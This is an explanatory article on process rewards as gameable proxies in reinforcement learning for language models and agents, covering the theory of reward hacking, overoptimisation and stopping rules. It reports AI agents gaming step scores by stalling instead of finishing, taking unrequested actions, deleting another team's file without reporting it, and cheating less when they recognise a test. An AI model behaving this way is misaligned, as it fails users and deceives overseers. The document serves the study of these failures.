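# Process rewards as gameable proxies: how to tell whether an intermediate training signal can be trusted

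## What a process reward is and what it stands in for

A process reward is a reward that an AI system receives during training for the intermediate steps of its work, such as a line of reasoning or a call to a software tool. An outcome reward is given once, for the final result. Developers use both in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which the system attempts tasks and learns from numerical scores. The steps usually matter because of what they lead to, so the process reward is a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of the goal people want. Training can raise the score for the steps while the results get worse, or while the system exceeds its permissions or does damage.

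### Policies, rollouts and scorers

A large language model first learns to predict text and then undergoes reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, something scores the attempt, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make higher-scoring behaviour more likely. Researchers call the model being trained the policy because it acts as a rule for choosing the next step given everything so far. A rollout is one complete attempt at a task, such as a written solution to a mathematics problem. For an agent, which is a model that acts through software, a rollout can include hundreds of clicks, searches and commands.

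Suppose the task is to repair a faulty program. An outcome reward might be 1 if the program passes its tests at the end and 0 otherwise. A process reward might add a small amount for opening the right file, or for reproducing the fault before trying to fix it. The process score is the measured value of the process reward on a set of attempts, and the process scorer is whatever produces that score.

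A process scorer can be a trained model, called a process reward model (PRM), which takes in the problem, the steps so far and the newest step, and returns a number for that step. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes PRMs that learn whether a step is correct in itself from PRMs that learn its value, roughly the chance that a solution continuing from there ends in the right answer. The two kinds will sometimes rate the same step differently, because a correct step may not help to reach the answer and a mistake may not affect it. Some designs score every token (a word or fragment of a word), while others merge neighbouring lines into one step.

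A general-purpose language model can also act as the judge, using a written rubric instead of special training. The simplest process scorer is a fixed rule in code, such as one that gives 0.1 points for every tool call that runs without an error.

All of these make mistakes, which can be measured by selection error and by the direction of the error. Selection error is the probability that a scorer gives the higher score to the worse of two attempts, with ties counting as one half. A coin toss has a selection error of 0.5. A scorer is optimistic if on average it rates attempts above their true worth, and pessimistic if it rates them below.

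### From scores to training updates

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), is a common way of turning scores into changes in behaviour. The policy attempts the same task several times, and the algorithm compares each rollout with the group:

A = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

A is the advantage. If it is positive, the update makes the behaviour in that rollout more probable; if it is negative, less probable. With a process reward in play, developers can calculate an advantage from each kind of reward and add the two:

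A = A_outcome + λ · A_process

The factor λ is the process-reward weight. Some implementations multiply the process reward by λ and add the outcome reward before normalising, which changes the numbers but not the idea.

If two of four rollouts of a task succeed, the outcome rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. If the process scores for the same rollouts are 0.6, 0.4, 0.9 and 0.1, their mean is also 0.5, but their standard deviation is about 0.29.

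| Rollout | Outcome reward | A_outcome | Process score | A_process | A at λ = 0.5 | A at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | +1 | 0.6 | +0.34 | +1.17 | +1.34 |
| B | 1 | +1 | 0.4 | −0.34 | +0.83 | +0.66 |
| C | 0 | −1 | 0.9 | +1.37 | −0.31 | +0.37 |
| D | 0 | −1 | 0.1 | −1.37 | −1.69 | −2.37 |

Rollout C failed, but its steps scored highest. At λ = 0.5 its advantage is negative, so training discourages it. The advantage turns positive near λ = 0.73, and at λ = 1 training reinforces the failed attempt. Whether this helps or hurts depends on whether C's steps deserved their score of 0.9.

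If all four rollouts fail, every outcome reward equals the group mean, so A_outcome is zero for every rollout and the process score alone determines what the policy learns from that task. This happens often on hard tasks, and it accounts for much of both the appeal and the risk of process rewards.

The table gives each rollout a single process score. When a scorer rates every step, *DeepSeekMath* normalises the step scores across the group and sets each step's advantage to the sum of the normalised scores from that step to the end of the rollout. Two steps in the same rollout can then have advantages of opposite sign.

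### Why developers began to score steps

An outcome reward is sparse. If an agent makes 60 clicks to book a flight and goes wrong at the 47th, a single zero at the end lowers the probability of all 60, including the 46 correct ones. If the agent succeeds despite some mistakes, the reward makes those mistakes more likely too. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. Liu and colleagues add that automatic outcome checks need a reference answer or a test suite, and many tasks have neither.

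Jonathan Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind made the first careful comparison of process and outcome feedback in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), using grade-school arithmetic problems. The two kinds of feedback led to about the same final-answer accuracy, and outcome feedback needed less labelling. To get correct steps as well as correct answers, the team needed either human feedback on steps or a learned reward model that imitated such feedback. Their best system had a final-answer error rate of 12.7%, down from the previous best of 16.8%. Among solutions with a correct final answer, the share with faulty reasoning fell from 14.0% to 3.4%.

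Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI found a larger benefit in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023). They collected about 800,000 human labels on individual steps of solutions to competition-style mathematics problems and trained a PRM on them. A fixed language model then wrote 1,860 solutions to each test problem, and the PRM picked one. Its pick was right on 78.2% of problems, compared with 72.4% for a reward model trained on outcomes and 69.6% for taking the most frequent answer. The PRM's lead grew with the number of candidate solutions. The researchers also argued that process supervision is the safer way to train.

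That experiment is the best-known evidence for process rewards, but it used the PRM only to select among candidates, not to train the policy. Optimisation pressure, meaning how hard and how long training or selection pushes towards a higher score, was considerable with 1,860 candidates, and the PRM still selected well. But the policy that produced those candidates had no chance to adapt to the PRM, whereas in reinforcement learning the policy adapts at every update.

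### Process rewards in 2026

According to a survey by Liu and colleagues, developers now use step-level scores to choose among finished answers or steer a search while the model runs, to filter the synthetic solutions on which models later train, and to supply the reward in reinforcement learning. For selection and search on multi-step problems, process reward models (PRMs) often beat models that score whole solutions, provided the step scores are reliable. Liu and colleagues judge the advantage less clear in reinforcement learning, where outcome rewards can do better and PRMs can suffer severe gaming because their signals are noisier. A developer can find out whether a process reward helps in a particular project only by running the outcome-only baseline, which is the same training run on the same budget without the process reward.

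Since the early mathematics papers, many of the steps being scored have become actions in live software, where nobody has a worked solution to compare against. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) presents the Universal Verifier, in which a language model judges the screenshots and actions of an agent that operates a web browser. The model first writes a rubric from the task description alone. An earlier version that wrote and scored the rubric in one step tended to invent criteria to fit whatever the agent had done. The model then matches screenshots to criteria, awards points, and separately checks for actions that nobody requested. The process score is the points earned divided by the points available, counting only the criteria that apply. For example, if the task is to buy organic blueberries, or ordinary ones when the shop has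 no organic ones, the score counts the criteria for organic blueberries if the shop has them and those for ordinary blueberries if it doesn't.

This scorer takes more compute than a fixed rule. Scoring a typical run with 47 screenshots and three criteria took 65 calls to a language model. It is also more likely to fail a good process than to pass a bad one. On 140 runs with expert labels, it failed 24% of those whose process the experts had judged a success and passed 4% of those they had judged a failure.

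### Outcome, authority and safety

A process score needs checking against something outside itself, and one check is too few.

The verified outcome is the final result as established by a check that played no part in the process reward and that the agent cannot alter. Tests that an agent can edit do not qualify, even if the training run uses them as its outcome reward. Rosset and colleagues report a process score and a yes-or-no outcome label for whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. They describe the two as independent signals, but one pipeline produces both from the same screenshots. For a policy trained on the process score, the outcome label would be useful but would not count as a verified outcome, since anything that misled the judge about the steps might also mislead it about the result. Human labels or a direct check of the order records would be better.

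An agent's authority is what the people it acts for have permitted it to do, even if it is able to do more. In one run that Rosset and colleagues examined, the user asked the agent to compare shipping costs for a car part at two shops, and the agent put the part in the shopping basket. This did no harm, since anyone can empty a basket, but the user had asked only for a comparison.

Safety is the absence of harmful or irreversible effects, and it needs its own measurement because an agent can do harm while carrying out an assigned task. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test in which an agent had to free up space in a shared build cache, a store of files that programmers reuse. The agent deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report. The deletion harmed the other team whether or not the instruction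 covered it, but a check on free disk space would have recorded a success.

Including authority and safety in the process score tends to hide violations of them. In the Universal Verifier, an unrequested action with real consequences almost always changes the outcome label to failure, but it only partly lowers the process score, in proportion to its seriousness. An agent that does everything else well can therefore take such an action and still get a fairly good process score.

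### When process and outcome disagree

Setting the process score against the outcome gives four combinations.

| | User's goal achieved | User's goal missed |
|---|---|---|
| High process score | Sound work that succeeded | Sound work that met an outside obstacle; a late slip that the scorer overlooked; or steps that raise the score without advancing the task |
| Low process score | An unexpected but valid route; luck; a forbidden shortcut; or a scorer that marks too harshly | Poor work that failed |

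Cases in the top right cell resemble gaming but are often innocent. Rosset and colleagues give the example of an agent that finds the correct product in an online shop, then meets a login wall it has no password for. The agent receives full process credit, but the outcome is a failure because the user receives nothing. Both judgements are right, because the process score measures how well the agent worked in the circumstances and the outcome measures whether the user got what they wanted. Training on the outcome alone would penalize the agent for the shop's login requirement, while training on the process score alone would give it full reward for a task that failed.

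To keep scoring fair, the rubric penalizes an agent only for what it can control. An agent loses no process points when a login wall, a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to keep out automated visitors), a sold-out item or a closed business stops it, as long as it reports the obstacle clearly. It does lose points for choosing the wrong product, fabricating information or giving up after one failed attempt. These rules are sensible, but a policy can still gain by making an ordinary failure look like an outside obstacle.

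This kind of disagreement is common for agents on the open web, even when they haven't been trained on the score. Rosset and colleagues ran the Universal Verifier on about 600 attempts by OpenAI's GPT-5 at WebTailBench, a collection of web tasks. The process passed in 63.5% of attempts and the outcome in 39.9%, so at least 23.6% of attempts passed on process but failed on outcome. For Fara-7B, a small Microsoft agent, the process passed in 39.6% and the outcome in 23.2%. Both agents are older than the verifier, so neither can have learned to exploit it. A developer needs to measure the gap between the two rates before training to see whether training widens it.

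Login walls explain only part of that gap. Annotators on the same project described runs that looked methodical but went wrong at the end. In one, the agent had to find the cheapest used Porsche that met certain conditions. It set every filter correctly, then chose a car even though a cheaper one was visible in the results. One annotator admitted trusting the process at first because the setup was right. Of 34 outcome verdicts that annotators changed after reading the verifier's reasoning, 31 went from success to failure. Annotators may have made some of these changes because the reasoning sounded confident, but the examples suggest that they had often missed real errors.

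People also agree less about process than about outcomes, so any process scorer for this kind of work is estimating something that careful people judge differently. When two people independently labelled the same runs, their agreement on outcomes, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.57. Their agreement on whether the process was good was 0.45, and it was 0.36 when the researchers derived the verdict from detailed rubric scores.

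### Reward hacking in current models

Reward hacking means raising the trained reward in a way that does not serve, or even damages, the goal it stands for. Formal definitions compare how the reward and the goal rank the same policies. The strongest models of late 2026 rarely hack rewards in standard tests, but rates vary widely between models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record that the AI security firm launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rates were 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 1.1% for GPT-6.2 Sol, and 8.0% and 18.6% for two of Google's Gemini 4 models. Faisal reports tracker rates of 4.1% for both Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. These estimates are imprecise, with a range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5. Low rates may also partly reflect models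 recognising a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment, which its author calls very tentative, in which Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs in one tempting environment, but in 7% once the prompt mentioned a benchmark of agent behaviour. Instructions also matter. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), which tested six frontier models, 33% of agents cheated in the first round after being told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted.

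## Why a process score can rise while the goal is missed

Suppose an agent has ten turns to repair a program. On each turn it either checks its work or submits, and submitting ends the attempt. Each check earns a process score of 1. A submission succeeds with probability 0.5 if the agent has made no checks, 0.7 after one check, and 0.8 after two or more. An attempt that runs out of turns without a submission fails. Training maximises

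reward = success + λ × (number of checks) − c × (number of turns)

where λ is the process-reward weight and c is a tiny cost per turn.

With λ = 0, a second check is worth making because it raises the chance of success by 0.1, but a third adds nothing, so the best policy checks twice and submits. Once λ is larger than c, every extra check increases the total reward, and the best policy checks nine times before submitting on the last turn. Submitting on that turn is worth 0.8 and a tenth check is worth λ, so if λ is above 0.8, the best policy never submits.

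| Process-reward weight | Best policy | Process score | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0 | Two checks, then submit | 2 | 0.8 |
| λ between c and 0.8 | Nine checks, then submit | 9 | 0.8 |
| λ above 0.8 | Ten checks, no submission | 10 | 0 |

The developer loses only time when the process score rises from 2 to 9, but loses every success when it rises from 9 to 10. The size of an increase in the process score is therefore a poor guide to the damage. The threshold for λ above which the agent stops submitting also depends on the task, because it equals the chance that a submission succeeds. On a hard task where that chance is 0.05, the agent stops submitting at any λ above 0.05.

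The scorer in this example makes no factual mistakes. Every check took place, and the first two were useful, but the scorer gives the ninth check the same point as the first. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) base their Proxy Compression Hypothesis on this kind of loss of detail. Under this hypothesis, an evaluator gives the same score to many different behaviours, and training steers the model towards the ones that are easiest to produce. They offer the hypothesis as a framework for organising known cases, and the formal results are narrower.

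### Hackable pairs of rewards

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Let J₁(π) be the total reward that policy π collects on average under one reward function, and J₂(π) the total under another. The two reward functions are hackable, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

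J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Two reward functions are hackable on a set of policies if the set contains a pair, π and π′, where moving from π to π′ raises the first reward and lowers the second. If the set contains no such pair, they are unhackable. In the ten-turn example, moving from nine checks and a submission to ten checks raises the process score from 9 to 10 and lowers success from 0.8 to 0, so the process score and success are hackable.

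Whether the process score and success form a hackable pair depends on which policies the set includes. If the agent always makes a fixed number of checks between zero and nine and then submits, more checks never reduce success, so the pair is unhackable on those ten policies. It becomes hackable if the agent may also choose the number of checks at random. A policy that submits at once half the time, and otherwise makes nine checks first, has an average process score of 4.5 and a success rate of 0.65. Checking twice every time gives a process score of 2 and a success rate of 0.8. The random policy has the higher process score but the lower success rate, even though every attempt still ends in a submission.

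Language models choose at random, sampling each word from a probability distribution. For such policies, Skalse and colleagues proved that if two non-trivial reward functions are unhackable with respect to each other on a set of policies that contains an open set, they rank all the policies in that set in the same order. A reward function is trivial if every policy earns the same total. An open set contains, around each of its policies, every policy that differs from it by a small enough change in the action probabilities. So a process reward that carries any information is safe in this sense only if it ranks policies exactly as the goal does. The same restriction applies if we consider only policies that come close to the best process score, because that set also contains an open set.

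The proof describes each policy by its visit counts, which record how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps discounted. Total reward is a weighted sum of these counts, so each reward function has one direction in which it rises fastest. If two reward functions have different directions, some small change in the policy raises one reward and lowers the other, and an open set of policies always has room for that change.

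The theorem assumes that the number of states and actions is finite, that there are at least two actions, that the agent can reach every state, and that the reward depends only on the current state and action. A process scorer that reads the whole history meets the last condition only if the history counts as part of the state.

For a finite set of policies, however, Skalse and colleagues proved that any reward function has a non-trivial, unhackable partner that is not equivalent to it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds the missing condition that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. Along a line, each reward can only rise, fall or stay level, so two non-trivial rewards must rank the policies in either the same order or the reverse order.

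Suppose a household robot chooses which of three rooms to clean, and its owner values all three equally. A reward for cleaning the attic and bedroom is unhackable. A reward for the attic alone is hackable, because cleaning only the attic scores higher than cleaning both other rooms, which the owner would prefer. Similarly, a rubric for an agent's steps can safely omit items as long as they matter less together than any single item it includes. A long task has many small items, so the omitted ones can add up to more than an included one.

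This definition is very strict. It counts any reversal, however small and however unlikely training is to reach it. It also counts policies with a low process score and excellent results, even though training on the process score would rarely find them. Skalse and colleagues write that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking".

### How training removes a correlation

Developers usually choose a process reward because higher scores went with better results in the attempts they had seen. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) start from this correlation. They call a proxy r-correlated if it has a positive correlation r with the true reward over the states and actions that a base policy visits. The base policy is usually the model before this stage of training. Under their definition, reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns less true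 reward than the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this definition as less strict than that of Skalse and colleagues. It is no longer reward hacking if the proxy and the true reward rank two policies in opposite orders, as long as both policies improve on the base.

Suppose the ten-turn agent cannot count its turns and submits with the same probability on each one. Training that rewards checks will lower that probability, and the correlation can disappear as a result.

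| Chance of submitting on each turn | Average process score | Success rate | Attempts with no submission | Correlation of process score with success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 62% | 0.1% | +0.21 |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 67% | 3% | +0.05 |
| 0.1 | 5.9 | 48% | 35% | −0.50 |

A developer who studied the agent in the first row would correctly find that attempts with more checks succeed more often. Only one attempt in a thousand breaks this pattern. Training first improves the success rate, but then makes these rare failures common, until attempts with more checks have worse results. This happens even at a low weight. With λ = 0.1, and ignoring the small cost of turns, the average training reward rises from 0.72 in the first row to 0.89 in the second and 1.07 in the third. The threshold of 0.8 protects only an agent that can plan its turns exactly.

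Laidlaw and colleagues found the same pattern in a traffic simulator where a few self-driving cars share the road with human drivers. The goal was short journeys for everyone, and the proxy was average speed. In normal driving, the two are correlated. The trained cars blocked the on-ramps, so traffic on the highway moved freely while the cars behind them waited indefinitely. Human drivers almost never do this, so the base policy's data contained no evidence of the problem.

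The team tested five environments in all. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, where higher is better. The last column shows the results with an added penalty for moving away from the states and actions that the base policy visits.

| Environment | Proxy | Base policy | Trained on proxy alone | Trained on proxy with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | Average speed | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 |
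| Pandemic policy | Omits political cost | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | Puts the cost of insulin first | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 |
| Chatbot | Small reward model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 |
| Watering tomatoes | Also pays for standing where all plants look watered | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 |

Every proxy correlated positively with the true reward under the base policy, but training on the proxy alone always gave worse results than no training. A positive correlation before training is therefore weak evidence that a proxy is safe to train on. The table does not show how common the problem is, because four of the five environments came from earlier work on reward hacking.

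The penalty comes from a theorem. With each gain measured in standard deviations under the base policy, Laidlaw and colleagues proved that

gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) × [gain in proxy − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

Here χ² measures how far the states and actions the trained policy visits have moved from those of the base policy. It grows quickly when the trained policy often does things the base policy rarely did. If r is 0.8, the proxy gain is 1 and χ² is 1, the true reward has risen by at least 0.5. Once χ² passes about 2.8, this lower limit falls below zero and the true reward may have dropped. The theorem doesn't apply if the trained policy does something the base policy never did.

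For agents, the distance from the base policy has to cover the situations they reach as well as the choices they make in each one. In the insulin simulator, a policy that gave only slightly less insulin at each step led to blood glucose far outside the healthy range. Measured one step at a time, that policy would have looked close to the base policy. The step-by-step distance and the distance that includes situations are the same for a chatbot that writes one reply, but they can differ when a model takes many steps.

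### What the process score does within a group

Under GRPO, a reward that is equal across the group has no effect on the update. Li and Shi (2026), in *RLVP*, use this to work out when a process reward matters. Let O be the outcome reward, Φ the process score and β the process-reward weight, written λ above. The combined reward is R = O + βΦ, and its variance within a group is

Var(R) = Var(O) + β²·Var(Φ) + 2β·Cov(O,Φ)

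The covariance is positive when rollouts with higher process scores also tend to succeed. Suppose the ten-turn agent produces four rollouts on a task that is hard for it, and all four fail.

| Rollout | Outcome reward | Process score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submitted after 1 check | 0 | 1 | −1.00 |
| Submitted after 2 checks | 0 | 2 | −0.71 |
| Submitted after 5 checks | 0 | 5 | +0.14 |
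| Made 10 checks, never submitted | 0 | 10 | +1.57 |

Var(O) and Cov(O,Φ) are both zero because the outcomes are identical, so the reward variance is β²·Var(Φ) = 12.25β². The mean reward is 4.5β and the standard deviation is 3.5β. GRPO subtracts the mean from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, so β cancels and the advantages are the same at β = 1 and β = 0.001. At either value, the update reinforces the one rollout that had no chance of success.

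*Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) identifies this cancellation as one reason a small weight is not a dependable safeguard. If the developer normalises the outcome and process rewards separately before adding them, the weight does not cancel out, and it controls the size of the process term. However, the process score still determines which failed rollouts the update favours.

Groups like this are common. If a policy succeeds on 5% of attempts and each group has eight rollouts, about 66% of groups contain no success. The outcomes are also identical when every rollout succeeds, which happens in about 17% of groups at a success rate of 80%. In those groups, the process score rewards a rollout with nine checks more than one with two.

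A process reward can still be useful. Li and Shi argue that a process signal is worth adding precisely when it varies where the outcome does not, although in their experiments policies trained on penalties alone learned to do nothing. But a group with identical outcomes provides no evidence about whether the process score tracks success. That evidence has to come from other tasks or from easier versions of the same one.

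In mixed groups both terms affect the advantage, and *MO-GRPO* (2025) proves that the advantage in GRPO correlates more strongly with the reward component of higher variance. Suppose half the rollouts succeed, so the outcome has a standard deviation of 0.5, and the number of checks has a standard deviation of 3.5 and is uncorrelated with success. At β = 1, the advantage has a correlation of 0.99 with the number of checks and 0.14 with success, even though the two terms have equal weight.

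Training can favour an easier reward even without this difference in scale. Li and colleagues studied a simplified choice between a behaviour that reliably earns a secondary reward and one that earns the main reward less reliably. If the first earns a reward of 1 on every attempt and the second earns 1 on nine attempts in ten, the first has the higher average. They proved that when the two rewards count equally, GRPO's average update leads to the easier behaviour from any starting point, even when the policy at first strongly favours the harder one.

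The experiments used Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters and added a reward for mathematics answers shorter than 200 tokens. When trained on correctness alone, the 4-billion model solved 63.4% of test problems within four tries. When trained on the sum of the two rewards, it solved 22.0%, and its answers averaged nine tokens, too short to include any working. It solved 21.3% when the weight on brevity was cut to 0.1, and 58.1% when brevity was rewarded only for correct answers.

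A second reward, given for answers that were negative numbers, had effects that would have been hard to predict from its weight. At a weight of 0.1, it did almost no harm to the larger model, which solved 61.6% of problems, but the smaller model fell from 48.1% to 4.0%. The models were small, the secondary rewards were chosen to be easy, and the rewards were given for complete answers. Step scores enter the same formulas, though, so a process reward that is easier to earn than success carries the same risk.

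### The overoptimisation curve

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) contains the best-known measurements of how a proxy fails under optimisation pressure. The experiments needed far more judgements than people could supply, so the team used a large reward model in place of human judges and called its score the gold reward. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained smaller reward models on those labels to serve as proxies. They optimised a language model against the proxies and tracked the gold reward as the proxy score rose.

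They measured the distance from the starting policy as d = √KL, where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For best-of-n selection, which generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, the gold reward followed

R = d(a − b·d)

and for reinforcement learning it followed

R = d(a − b·log d)

with a and b fitted to the data in each case. Both curves rise and then fall. By the first formula, the entire gain has disappeared at twice the distance of the peak. By the second it disappears at about 2.7 times that distance. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller b, so their curves fell more slowly.

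Gao and colleagues also explain why random error alone can't produce the fall. Suppose the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Selecting for a high proxy score then selects partly for lucky noise. If the two have equal variance, each extra point of proxy score brings half a point of gold reward on average, so the gold reward rises more slowly than the proxy but never declines. It declines only if the scorer is systematically wrong about the kind of response that training moves towards, for example because it learned to favour length from examples in which longer answers were better. A scorer's selection error combines random and systematic mistakes in one number, so two scorers with the same selection error can behave very differently in training.

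Later work has extended the curve. Direct alignment methods train a model on preference data without a separate reward model, but *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula fits them too, with half the error of a simple quadratic. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) derives an exact expression for the loss from training on a proxy, where the difference between the gold and proxy rewards appears in an exponential. It also explains theoretically why averaging several reward models helps.

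The largest change concerns data. Gao and colleagues saw that more comparisons gave better results but found no clean rule. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proved that in a simplified model the gain can't exceed

σ·√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where K is the allowed KL divergence, M the number of comparisons, σ the spread of the gold reward and p the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Whichever of the two terms is smaller sets the limit. With p = 0.01, 3,000 comparisons support a KL of about 4.1, and 300,000 support about 8.7. Moving the policy further than that can't raise the limit, and it risks the decline that Gao and colleagues measured. A hundred times more data therefore buys only about twice the room.

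Aouad and colleagues tested how peak gold reward depends on the number of comparisons, M, using between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and a 70-billion-parameter gold model. For their smallest proxy, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward, compared with 57.1% for growth in proportion to M. Plain log M explained 99.0%, so the slow growth is more certain than its exact shape. They used best-of-n selection and a mathematical approximation to reinforcement learning, and left policy training to future work.

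All these experiments scored complete responses. A process scorer gives a policy many more scores to raise in each rollout, so the constants measured for whole responses may not apply. Gao and colleagues also warned that their models were too weak to manipulate a scorer deliberately and that the trends might not hold for stronger ones. That warning matters more in 2026, because some models now behave differently when a prompt mentions a benchmark.

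### A rule for stopping early

If the true reward rises before it falls, a developer could try to stop training near the peak. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) presents a stopping rule that provably avoids the decline under certain assumptions. Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

Their explanation again uses visit counts. The visit counts of all possible policies form a solid with flat faces, and training moves through it in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. If this direction is less than 90 degrees from the one that raises the goal fastest, training improves both at first. When training reaches a face, it must turn and continue along it, and the new direction may lead away from the goal. For the agent that checks its work, the ten-turn limit acts roughly like a face. Extra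 checks do no harm while the agent has turns to spare, but at the limit it can add a check only by giving up the submission.

The rule needs an angle θ that is at least as large as the true angle between the proxy and the goal. Training continues as long as

(rise in proxy reward) / (distance moved in visit counts) ≥ sin(θ) × ‖proxy‖

where ‖proxy‖ is the fastest possible rise per unit of distance. This condition keeps the direction of movement within 90° − θ of the proxy, and so within 90° of the goal, which means that the true reward can't fall. If θ is 30 degrees, training stops when the path has turned more than 60 degrees from the proxy.

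The guarantee assumes a finite environment, known visit counts and a correct θ. If the real angle is larger than θ, the decline can be as bad as with no rule. The rule is guaranteed to pick the best stopping point only if the proxy also rises more and more slowly per unit of distance. Otherwise, training may stop at a worse point but still avoids the decline.

Karwowski and colleagues tested the theory on small grids, trees and randomly generated environments, with 30,400 combinations of settings and proxies. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of them. With the correct angle, the stopping rule prevented every decline. But it also lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment, because it stops as soon as further optimization could reduce performance on any goal within the angle.

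For a language model, the states include every possible history of text and tool results, so nobody can calculate the visit counts exactly. Rollouts can be used to estimate them, but Karwowski and colleagues expect this to take a lot of computation and give noisy results. The angle between the proxy and true rewards is even harder to estimate, and they suggest using a trusted but costly measure of the true reward, such as expert judgement. A developer who has such a measure can also use it to check the policy directly during training.

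### What the theory does not settle

These results show that a process score and a goal can diverge and describe the conditions that make this possible, but they do not predict whether or when the two will diverge in a particular run. Even a deliberately flawed proxy may cause no trouble. Skalse and colleagues cite a study by Pan and colleagues, who built flawed proxies for nine settings and saw reward hacking in five.

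The formulas that come closest to a prediction need information that a developer lacks in advance. To fit a and b in the overoptimisation curve, a developer must measure the gold reward during optimisation, then repeat the fit for each new scorer or kind of task. The theorem by Li and colleagues describes where training ends up after unlimited updates. In their experiments with the smaller model and the reward for negative answers, lower weights delayed the collapse, so a run that stopped early enough would have looked safe.

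Chance also matters, because a policy can learn only from behaviour it tries. An agent that submits with probability 0.5 on each turn goes ten turns without submitting about once in 1,000 attempts. A short run may never include such an attempt, while a run of 8,000 rollouts would include about eight, and each could receive a high advantage. As the agent learns to check more, these attempts become more frequent, which makes the next update stronger. True reward can then collapse after a long period of improvement. Skalse and colleagues note this pattern in earlier experiments. Because the process score keeps rising throughout, the change can be detected only by measuring the verified outcome repeatedly.

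## Recognising the failure in real training runs

Researchers have documented this failure in film editing, mathematics, the judging of written answers, data science and a household game. The process score usually rose while the results got worse or stayed poor. The agents raised it in different ways, some of which are easy to see in a transcript.

### Work that never ends

The most detailed case comes from film editing. In *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B, an open model with 9 billion parameters, on four tasks in making a film trailer. In Content Selection, the agent picks shots from a pool. In Narrative Sequencing, it puts shuffled shots in order. In Rough Cut, it decides where each shot starts and stops. In Fine Cut, it adds dialogue, music and transitions and produces the finished video. The agent has up to 100 turns and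 can call several tools in each.

Training ran for 50 updates on 716 tasks from 43 films, and the team held back 81 tasks from six other films for testing. The process scorer was a language model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, which read the agent's actions and rated each turn +1, 0 or −1. A turn received +1 for new information relevant to the task, a confirmed correction, or an edit that clearly moved the task forward. Routine file operations received 0, and observed errors received −1. Each turn's score was the average of three ratings.

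The outcome reward came from other sources. For the first two jobs, a formula compared the agent's shots, or their order, with the real trailer. For Fine Cut, a different model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged the finished videos. For Rough Cut, the reward combined that model's judgement with a formula. The process-reward weight λ was 0.5.

After update 30, the process score kept rising but the outcome score fell. By the end of training, the policy did worse in three of the four jobs than one trained on outcomes alone.

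| Training | Content Selection | Narrative Sequencing | Rough Cut | Fine Cut | All tasks | Attempts cut off by a limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.657 | 0.303 | 0.205 | 0.152 | 0.284 | 1.5% |
| Outcome reward only | 0.821 | 0.500 | 0.356 | 0.201 | 0.413 | 0.3% |
| Process reward, fixed weight | 0.482 | 0.46 | 0.276 | 0.239 | 0.334 | 44.1% |
| Process reward, weight lowered to zero | 0.804 | 0.552 | 0.348 | 0.293 | 0.447 | 6.2% |

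(The figure of 0.46 follows from the other scores in its row.)

Under the fixed weight, the failure showed up as unfinished work, with 44.1% of attempts reaching a limit on turns or text before the agent declared itself done. The agent averaged 82 turns and 166 tool calls per attempt, compared with 45 turns and 52 calls for the policy trained on outcomes alone. Late in training, it kept gathering evidence and often stopped without committing to a result. An attempt that leaves no valid file scores zero, however carefully the agent studied the film. In Content Selection, the fixed-weight policy averaged 0.482, compared with the 0.478 an agent would have scored by submitting every candidate shot.

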